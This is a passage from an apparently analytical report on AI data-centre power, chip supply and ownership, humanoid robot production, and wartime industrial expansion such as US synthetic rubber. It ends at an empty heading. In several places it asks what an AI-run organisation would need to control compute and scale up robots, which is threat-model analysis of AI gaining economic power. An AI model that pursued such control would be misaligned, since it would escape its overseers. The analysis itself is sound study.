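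Many American developers have responded by planning their own gas plants beside the data centre. They avoid the wait for a grid connection but have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA calculates that such a plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the site demands, because it has no grid backup and the load fluctuates unusually sharply. An AI data centre's power use can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. When the agency checked, developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these American projects. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, which would be at most about a quarter of the new data-centre capacity.

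Batteries help with the swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. A utility may connect a site sooner if the site can cut its demand for a few hours when the grid is short of power. Cutting demand is probably the quickest remedy because it requires no new transmission line, but the owner has to let some very expensive chips stand idle occasionally.

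### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022 that performs about 2 quadrillion operations per second (2 PFLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers, a low precision that suits AI. A chip twice as fast at these operations counts as two H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that manufacturers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents in total, or about 30 million PFLOP/s. It is less certain how much useful work this capacity represents.

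The chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its power figures cover only the rated draw of the chips, and that a whole site needs about twice as much. That suggests the sites housing the chips need around 20 gigawatts, about half a per cent of the world's average electricity generation.

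The stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was even faster in 2023. Shipments of Google's in-house AI chips, which Broadcom supplies, doubled in capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, somebody who owned every AI chip on Earth and then stopped buying would have only 40 per cent of the world's capacity a year later. An organisation that wanted lasting control of compute would therefore need to control the supply of new chips.

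OpenAI's computing power grew mostly because the company used more electricity, and less because chips improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the power capacity OpenAI disclosed rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold over the same two years. Each gigawatt therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much computing at the end as at the start, a gain of about a third a year.

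These figures are hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by a third, power demand nearly doubles each year. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25 per cent a year, half the rate it recorded for 2025. Either chip sales will slow sharply, efficiency will improve much faster, or the IEA's forecast is too low. The agency expects bottlenecks to restrain growth in the next few years and thinks demand could exceed its central projection after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

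### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, because of its own chips. Epoch infers who owns the chips from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, so its figures somewhat understate the Chinese share.

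The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing hardware, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and DeepMind may well have been using more than OpenAI.

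Together these five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 40 per cent of the 15 million sold. Epoch AI likewise concluded that the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's operational supply. Much of the rest runs advertising, search and social-media feeds. The developers could therefore keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of existing production, but then they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

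An AI-run firm that leases its computing capacity also has less control over it, because the firm can lose access when the contract ends and the owner may be a competitor. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Some owners lack full control too, because they share their data centres with outside investors or have pledged them as security for loans, which gives lenders some influence.

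### Limits on chip supply

In a passage of its November report quoted by Asianet Newsable, the IEA says that advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment are all in short supply, and that it expects the shortages to last for years. Tom's Hardware introduced its account of the report with a more one-sided claim, that power grids, not AI chips, are the real bottleneck.

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and a shortage at any of them holds up the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. To draw the finest patterns, it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML sold fewer than fifty of them in 2024 and again in 2025. The mirrors and lasers in each machine also come from single suppliers, so ASML cannot double its output just by hiring more people. A new chip factory takes years to build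 and more time to reach a high share of working chips.

The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The IEA reports a shortage and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Finally, advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a shared base, which requires another set of scarce machines.

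Money is not the immediate constraint. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and that in May 2026 they were on course to spend $600 billion to $700 billion that year. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan for 2026 to about $220 billion. The five largest technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas.

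The IEA anticipates another $4 trillion of investment connected with data centres by 2030, including power equipment. That averages $800 billion a year over five years, not far above what four companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's spending also covers things like warehouses, but it suggests that the agency expects spending to grow considerably more slowly from 2027. Quartz also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that $5.2 trillion of investment will be needed by 2030. Either sum is too large for companies to pay from their own funds, so they will have to borrow or bring in investors. A fall in confidence could then slow construction even if chips and power were plentiful.

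### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the wait for power by putting data centres in space. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time and can produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground. Google announced a research programme, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025, with two test satellites planned for early 2027, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Avoiding grid queues and planning disputes is a better reason to do this than saving on electricity, which makes up only about 6 per cent of a site's yearly cost on the estimate above. However, the satellites would need the same scarce chips as a site on the ground, would be hard to repair, and could shed heat only by radiating it. Radiating a gigawatt at around room temperature would take more than a square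 kilometre of radiator. Google estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram, from well over $1,000 now, before the costs became comparable, and thought this might happen by the mid-2030s. Orbital data centres are physically possible but unlikely to supply much computing before 2030.

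## Measurements of robots: numbers, prices and work done

The humanoid robot industry is still tiny compared with the AI chip industry. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects makers to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and earn about $1.6 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Nvidia earns more than twenty times as much from the chips in a single one-gigawatt data centre. Most of the world's robot labour comes from other machines, such as arms that weld car bodies and wheeled carriers that move warehouse shelves.

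### Five kinds of robot

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022. The last column below converts their doubling times into yearly growth.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
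| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so their number is a poor guide to industrial capacity. Robot arms matter much more to factories. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, most of them arms. Humanoid shipments in 2025 and the first half of 2026 total less than 1 per cent of that number.

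Denain and Rivière warn against reading much into the humanoid trend. Doubling output is easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. They trust the quadruped trend more, since quadrupeds already inspect and guard sites. They still give the humanoid figures some weight, because makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines and could speed up further if the robots became useful.

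### Humanoid shipments in 2026

The rapid growth continued in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times its figure for the same months of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). These increases imply a doubling time of five to six months, about the same as before.

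Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97 per cent of these shipments to Chinese makers. Gasgoo gives China 78 per cent of IDC's total, but that probably refers to robots delivered in China, not robots made there. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, had between 35 and 44 per cent of the world market, depending on the estimate, and Unitree, from Hangzhou, had about 31 per cent. American companies shipped far fewer robots. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026).

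In October 2026 Tesla told its shareholders that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that the company gave neither a price nor the number built. The first robots will stay at Tesla to practise tasks and collect training data. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), although he warned investors that output would grow slowly at first. Makers worldwide shipped about 850 humanoids a week in the first half of 2026.

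### What counts as a humanoid

China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Heute (2026), while Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics Global expect shipments of only 50,000 to 60,000 worldwide. Makers can build robots without selling them, but the gap is probably due more to differing definitions of a humanoid.

UBTECH's sales figures show how much a count of humanoid robots depends on the definition. The Shenzhen company reportedly sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, which would make it the world's largest seller. HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10* (2026) splits the total into 921 full-size robots and 15,202 smaller ones. The company counts a humanoid as full-size if it is over 160 centimetres tall, has a processor capable of at least 200 trillion operations per second, and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled, according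 to 证券时报's *优必选上半年营收12.7亿元 同比大幅增长104.2%*.

UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) confirms the figure of 921 full-size humanoids. These robots and related services brought in 590.3 million yuan, or about 641,000 yuan ($95,000) per robot. All the other humanoids brought in 32.7 million yuan, or about 2,150 yuan ($320) each. The full-size robots made up 6 per cent of the units but 95 per cent of the humanoid revenue. The small ones include the AI Wukong, which UBTECH promoted through football livestreams, and a desktop robot for schools.

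Counterpoint Research evidently leaves out small robots, since it gives UBTECH 4.4 per cent of the market, or about 970 robots, which is close to the full-size figure. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese group, includes small and wheeled robots. It claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 in the half-year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

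Small robots might also explain much of the ministry's forecast. If UBTECH sells as many in the second half of the year as in the first, it will add about 30,000 to the total. PrimeBOT, which makes personal robots for homes, shops and schools, finished its 10,000th in November, two weeks after its 5,000th, according to Global Times. Adding both companies' robots to the research firms' forecasts gives 90,000 to 100,000.

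Whether wheeled robots count as humanoids is also disputed. AgiBot's G series has a human-like torso on a wheeled base, and Unitree argues that such a machine isn't a humanoid, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Unitree has a commercial reason to object, since it might lead the market if only robots with legs counted. Wheels are often an advantage for work on a flat factory floor, because they are steadier than legs and use less energy.

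### What the money buys

Prices for robots that meet at least one definition of "humanoid" vary by a factor of about 300. The UBTECH figures below are average revenue per robot, Tesla's is a target price, and the others are starting prices.

| Robot | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH small humanoid | $320 | A toy or teaching aid |
| Cheapest quadrupeds | $1,600 | A walking machine without arms |
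| PrimeBOT Q1 or T1 | $3,000 | A personal robot for homes, shops and schools |
| Unitree G1 | $16,000 | A child-sized walking robot, popular for research |
| Tesla Optimus | $20,000–30,000 | Not yet on sale |
| Unitree H1 | $90,000 | An adult-sized walking robot |
| UBTECH full-size humanoid | $95,000 | A robot for industry or commerce, with services |

The Unitree and Tesla prices come from La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026). The quadruped price comes from Denain and Rivière, who note that Chinese makers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90 per cent. The G1 outsells every other humanoid, but it is only about 1.3 metres tall and too weak for most factory work.

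Even the expensive robots need preparation before they can work. UBTECH describes a service in which its engineers assess the customer's needs, test the task by operating the robot remotely, collect data and train a model for the task. Part of the $95,000 therefore pays for human labour. A factory saves little by buying a cheap robot body if engineers must spend weeks training it for each new job.

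### Robots at work

Only a minority of new humanoids go to factories or warehouses. According to Counterpoint Research, 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. El Diario Web reports the rest of Counterpoint's breakdown as 34 per cent for entertainment, 27 per cent for research and data collection, and 19 per cent for guiding visitors and shoppers. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot has over 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park in southern China, and 100 working as shopping guides at ASDA stores.

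Smart Analytics Global claims that "industrial and commercial" uses make up over 70 per cent of shipments, which TechRepublic took as evidence that robots are moving into the workplace. The figure seems to contradict Counterpoint's breakdown, but the two firms may be sorting the same robots differently. Counterpoint's categories also add up to about 70 per cent if "commercial" includes stage shows and shop guides.

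The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a Figure 02 robot worked for eleven months and helped make more than 30,000 cars. La Opinión mistakenly calls it the newer Figure 03. According to Figure's own account, published in November 2025, the robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

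Figure's robot worked about 26 hours a week, less than a full-time job, and loaded 72 parts an hour. Each car needed three parts, and Figure's target was to load all three and be ready for the next set within 84 seconds, or about 129 parts an hour. Over the whole trial, the robot averaged a little over half its target pace. It may have spent time waiting for the production line, or the early months may have been slow. Figure also aimed for over 99 per cent accuracy and no human interventions during a shift, but it did not publish how often people had to step in, so an outsider cannot work out how much labour the robot saved.

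Warehouse humanoids mostly carry boxes. La Opinión reports that about 250 of Agility Robotics' Digit robots work in logistics, some of them at the warehouse operator GXO. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digits had moved over 100,000 plastic crates in more than a year of work at a GXO site in Georgia. One person moving two crates a minute could do the same in about five months of full-time work. Amazon, by contrast, had deployed a million robots by mid-2025, most of them wheeled. UBTECH's accounts show that its logistics business earned 137 million yuan in the first half of 2026, all of it from non-humanoid robots.

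AgiBot's wheeled G2 robot inspects tablet computers at a factory in Nanchang. Gasgoo reports that it keeps up with the production line while testing the tablets' sound, ports and radio emissions. This is useful work, but the line delivers the same product to the same place every time, which makes the job much easier.

### Robots that make robots

UBTECH uses its own humanoids in a factory that makes humanoids. Vesti.bg, relaying a report by Gasgoo, describes wheeled Cruzr robots that unpack parts, stack pallets, load machines and carry components alongside human workers. The factory finishes a robot every ten minutes and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year. At that pace, it could make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in six months, which suggests that demand currently limits its output more than the assembly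 line does.

The humanoids in this factory fetch and carry. Nothing in the account suggests that they build the joints, motors or circuit boards, and many of those parts come from other companies. Fixed robot arms have done more of the work of building robots, and for longer. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own arms to build more of them for decades, and says parts of its factories can run unattended for weeks. People still maintain the machines and design the products, and other factories supply the materials.

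### Hands, batteries and breakdowns

A dexterous robot can grasp objects of many shapes and adjust its grip as they move. Cameras help it find an object but are less useful once its fingers cover the object. People then rely on touch to tell how hard they are pressing and whether the object has begun to slip. UBTECH has added cameras at the wrist and reports that, in the laboratory, its robots now succeed in 75 per cent of attempts at picking up, loading, unloading and placing material.

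A success rate of 75 per cent is far too low for unattended work. On BMW's 84-second cycle, a robot with that rate would fail about once every six minutes. At 99 per cent, it would fail about once every two hours and twenty minutes, and at 99.9 per cent about once every 23 hours. Somebody has to notice and fix each failure, so much of the saving in labour comes from the last percentage point.

Battery life is a smaller problem. A G1 runs for about two hours on a charge. If recharging took as long as working, a factory would need two robots for every post. UBTECH says its newest industrial model can change batteries in two minutes, which nearly removes the lost time but requires spare batteries and somewhere to charge them.

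Much less is known about how long humanoids last. Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average number of hours a machine runs between breakdowns. A robot that runs for 190 hours and then needs 10 hours of repair is available 95 per cent of the time. La Opinión points out that this may not be good enough for a production line, where one stoppage can halt the whole line. If twenty such robots worked in sequence with no buffer of parts between them, all twenty would be running at once only 36 per cent of the time.

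Makers of industrial arms commonly claim tens of thousands of hours between failures. Comparable figures for humanoids are scarce, and Heute notes that their durability in daily use is hardly documented. Figure found that the forearm of its BMW robot failed more often than any other part because of the wiring and electronics packed into it. Musk has said that Tesla still needs to stop Optimus from wearing out after a short period of use, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the hands remain the hardest part of the design.

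Durability can matter more than price. A $25,000 robot that lasts 2,000 hours costs $12.50 per hour of work, before electricity and repairs. If it lasted 20,000 hours, it would cost $1.25 an hour. Repairs could then cost more than the robot. If a technician who charges $50 an hour spent an hour on it after every 20 hours of work, that would add $2.50 an hour, even with free parts. An AI-run organisation without human workers would also need robots that could do these repairs, and replacing a damaged finger joint is harder than most of the jobs humanoids do now.

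### Do robots need human hands?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks companies are wasting their money on humanoid hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he objects to their main method, training robots on videos of people doing tasks, because a video shows how the fingers move but does not record the forces they feel. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks points out that AI learned to recognise speech and images from data that engineers already knew how to record, but nobody yet has a good way to collect, store or replay what these receptors detect.

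He illustrates the point with an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, in which a woman lights a match, then takes about four times as long to do it again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but she still lights the match. A robot four times slower than a person might be good enough if it were cheap and worked all night, although it would lack the woman's lifetime of practice with fingers that could feel.

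Damon Binder argues that simple grippers and redesigned workplaces would suffice. Manufacturers already adapt work to robots by making parts that snap together or delivering them to an arm in a fixed position. Denain and Rivière offer some support from newer research, noting that software has often made up for limited hardware in robotics and that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. People who use a split-hook prosthesis, which has two metal fingers and no sense of touch, can also do a wide range of manual work, which suggests that a crude hand can do a lot when it is well controlled.

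Robots can also benefit from touch without having a human-like hand. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with force sensors and a gripper made of paddles and small conveyor belts. Amazon said the robot could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses and would alert a person to help with the rest.

Brooks and Binder disagree less than they might seem to. Brooks expects the successful "humanoids" of fifteen years from now to have wheels and a variety of grippers, and he doubts only that machines with human-like hands will soon match human skill. He also warns that a full-size walking robot can badly injure anyone nearby if it falls, and advises people to stay three metres away. A workplace without people would avoid that danger and would also be easier to redesign around grippers.

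Binder's argument is therefore strongest for new factories that make large numbers of similar things, and weaker for maintaining what people have already built. An electrician who repairs an old substation has to reach into cramped spaces, free corroded bolts and handle cables that bend unpredictably, and nobody can redesign every substation at once. An AI-run organisation could build its own factories to suit simple robots, but it would probably need human workers for much longer to keep the existing grid running.

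## The historical record of sudden industrial expansion

If a robot could do most manual jobs for less than a worker's wage, buyers would want far more robots than existing factories could make. The robot industry has never faced such a jump in demand, so Denain and Rivière studied six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for another manufactured product. They compared the yearly growth of output before and after each shock. A multiplier of 2 in the table means that output doubles every year. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

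| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
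| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the Second World War, whole economies turned to military production, and car factories made tanks and aircraft. Output grew for years, then fell sharply as soon as the orders stopped. During the war in Ukraine, most industry in the United States and the European Union kept making civilian goods, which may explain why shell production grew more slowly than tank production had in the Second World War.

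Production of FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, rose from small workshops to more than 2 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with the drone figure of only 32 per cent growth a year. Output of all drones worldwide has grown at about that rate, so the figure may include many drones unrelated to the war.

### How the United States built a rubber industry

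Synthetic rubber is the closest of the six cases to humanoid robots, because the industry was tiny before demand jumped. American companies made barely 8,000 tonnes in 1941, most of it unsuitable for tyres, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). Early in 1942 Japan overran Southeast Asia and cut off 97 per cent of the United States' natural rubber supply. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) traces the attempt to replace that supply.

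The main synthetic rubber, called GR-S, combined three parts butadiene with one part styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so the government could not divert an existing supply. Standard Oil of New Jersey had proposed a synthetic rubber industry in 1939, and a government committee recommended capacity for 100,000 tons a year in July 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, doubted that the country needed it. He cancelled the programme in February 1941, then agreed to a smaller one in May. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

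Construction went quickly once it began. Union Carbide started work on its first butadiene unit at Institute, West Virginia, in April 1942 and had it running in January 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The units that turned the chemicals into rubber took seven months to build. At the peak, nearly 7,000 people worked on the site in twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. But Union Carbide had begun looking for a process in August 1940, 31 months before the first shipment of rubber.

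The synthetic rubber plants competed with the rest of the war effort for boilers, valves, pumps and stainless steel. President Roosevelt appointed a committee to investigate, and in September 1942 it warned of "a military and a civilian collapse". *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) found that only a few materials were scarce everywhere. More often the country had enough of a material, but officials had let it go to less essential uses or had kept changing the allocation rules. The committee expected 400,000 tons of GR-S synthetic rubber in 1943 if construction kept to schedule, and less than 200,000 if it slipped by four months.

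The lower figure was right. The Polymer Science Learning Center, a teaching website, gives output of GR-S as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Production therefore grew 49-fold in 1943, 3.7-fold in 1944 and only 13 per cent in 1945. Much of this growth rate came from starting near zero, which a single yearly multiplier does not show.

The choice of process also mattered. Standard Oil had designed the programme around butadiene from petroleum, which suited its business but relied on untested methods. Plants that made butadiene from alcohol were simpler and needed less of the scarce equipment. Three of them opened in 1943, and by the end of June 1944 they had made 76 per cent of all the butadiene. The three largest petroleum plants started only in 1944 and ran below their rated capacity.

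By then butadiene was no longer the bottleneck. Synthetic rubber took longer than natural rubber to work into finished goods, and for most of 1944 the country lacked enough milling machines. Labour ran short later that year, and carbon black, a powder that strengthens tyres, ran short early in 1945. The most serious problem was natural rubber. Manufacturers had to blend it with the synthetic kind, so synthetic rubber piled up unused as the stock of natural rubber ran down. Official experts had predicted in 1942 that no more than 10 per cent of the country's rubber would have to be natural. The U.S. Senate's *Synthetic Rubber* (1958), a study by the economist Robert Solo, puts the actual share at about 30 per cent by the end of the war, and at 100 per cent for aircraft and large truck tyres.

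### From wartime growth to robots

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range fits the four cases other than rubber and drones. They multiply the present growth of each kind of robot by the same factor. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, and a shock would raise that to 3.2- to 5-fold. They estimate that output would then double every 5 to 8 months instead of every 10. Output of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

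One projection assumes that demand for humanoid robots jumps at the end of 2027, when growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months and makers are producing about 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime acceleration would raise production to between 10 million and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The upper figure requires output to grow about 5.3-fold a year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases. It is so high because the method multiplies a growth rate that is already very fast. American tank output is the only case that was more than doubling every year before the shock, and its growth then sped up by a factor of 1.7. Applying the same factor to robots would give about 17 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière themselves reach a lower estimate when they look at the factories and parts that robots need.

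### Factories and staff

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is the best that China could do with unlimited money, and that ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an old one is quicker, and Ford took eight to ten months to refit a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, for electric cars. The speed of construction at Institute in 1942 suggests that Western countries could also build new plants faster if they worked around the clock and gave the project priority for equipment.

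Companies would need about 10 square kilometres of factory floor to make 10 million humanoids a year, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Most of the staff would not need advanced skills and could train while the factories were being built.

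The floor-area estimate depends heavily on one small factory, Agility Robotics' RoboFab. Agility wants to make 10,000 robots a year there, and the estimate assumes it will make 6,000, but it now makes only 150 to 500. Agility also plans to employ 500 people there. With the same number of staff per unit of floor area, an industry making 10 million humanoids would employ nearly 800,000 people. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 is less than 1 per cent of China's manufacturing workforce. A shortage of final-assembly staff therefore seems unlikely to hold production back for long, although these figures exclude the people who make the parts.

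### Gearboxes and other parts

Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer, a precision gearbox between the motor and the joint, trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The simple design that Denain and Rivière analysed has six planetary gearboxes, which suit joints that bear weight, and four cycloidal gearboxes, which often go in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough of each for 500,000 such humanoids.

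That ceiling is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so reducers did not limit output then. But reaching it would require every suitable reducer in the world to go to humanoids, and makers of robot arms and other machines want them too. More dexterous hands would lower the ceiling further. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators (motor-driven joints) in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers.

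Reducer makers can expand more easily than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily, and their customers are often nearby, which helps them improve designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without any shock, and think it could rise 10-fold to 30-fold with one.

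Other parts would then run short, as milling machines did after butadiene. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take about eight times the world's present output of torque sensors, nearly seven times its output of planetary roller screws and more than twice its output of servo motors. Those multiples may be too high, because public data probably omit some manufacturers. Cameras, bearings and batteries are already plentiful enough.

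### How many humanoids by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière use factory construction delays and the supply of reducers to estimate how many humanoids the world could be making at the end of 2030, three years after demand jumps. The last column shows the average growth that would be needed to reach each range from a starting rate of 200,000 a year.

| Humanoids a year | Their judgement | Yearly growth needed |
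|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 2.0-fold to 2.5-fold |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule | 2.9-fold to 3.7-fold |
| Over 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands | Over 4.2-fold |

The lowest range requires slightly faster growth than Soviet tank production achieved. The middle range requires slightly faster growth than American fighter production achieved, and reaching 15 million requires growth close to that of American tank production. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, so output would have to grow faster than these averages in the following two years.

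All three estimates depend largely on how much gearbox output grows. A 10-fold to 30-fold rise would support 5 million to 15 million humanoids, which is almost exactly the range from the plausible estimate to the exceptional one. If gearbox makers expanded more slowly, the estimates would fall in proportion unless designers found a way to use fewer gearboxes per robot.

Drone production could grow sooner than humanoid production because drone makers depend less on purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think that 100 million to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the end of 2030, up from about 16 million in 2025. Humanoid makers may not be able to start in workshops as Ukraine's drone makers did. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect 99.99 per cent reliability, and that humanoids must meet existing safety rules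 for industrial machines, whereas the drone industry developed under few rules.

### War powers, demand and better management

Wartime governments had powers that companies lack. The American government paid for and owned 51 rubber plants, at a cost of about $700 million. Streb, in *Some Insights from a Comparison of the German and US-American Synthetic Rubber*, found that firms would not make synthetic rubber without guaranteed prices and sales, because natural rubber was so cheap. According to the U.S. Senate study, the main job of the official in charge was to win scarce equipment from other war programmes. The government also rationed petrol and imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, purely to save tyres. An AI-run organisation that wanted to expand at wartime speed would probably need a government to use such powers on its behalf.

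Demand for capable robots might make up for some of this. Billions of people do physical work, and a machine that could replace them cheaply would be worth far more than any product in the table. Its makers could raise enormous sums without a government guarantee and would have a strong incentive to remove every bottleneck.

Urgent, well-funded expansions sometimes fail, so a list of successes gives too favourable a picture. Field describes two other attempts to relieve the rubber shortage. Congress paid for plantations of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but the plants take four years to mature, and farmers ploughed up most of them before they yielded much. Officials also expected 60,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1943 but got only 26,200.

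In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, thinks production could reach a billion robots within five years if companies converted existing industry. Car makers handle enough material for this, since a car weighs about as much as twenty humanoids and the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. But they do not make the precision reducers that robots need. Without car factories, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion, even if it doubled every year.

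Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up expansion to between 2 and 10 times the historical pace. Denain and Rivière leave this out because they assume that ordinary engineers and managers stay in charge. They also leave out robots that build robots, which could shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. The rubber programme gives a rough idea of what better management alone might achieve. It took about three years from an agreed design in November 1940 to large-scale output, and at least one of those years passed before anyone started a butadiene plant. Without that delay, the programme would have been about one and a half times as fast. To reach even the bottom of Todd's range, the managers would also have had to shorten construction, which already ran day and night.

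## Engineering estimates of work per gigawatt and of energy payback

The managers of the American rubber programme had to recruit thousands of people before they could make anything. An AI-run organisation could buy or build much of its workforce in the form of servers and robots, so we can estimate how many workers it could have from the power and money available to it. Damon Binder has published figures that make such an estimate possible. He has a doctorate in physics and works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making foundation, according to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*

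### What one gigawatt of computing can do

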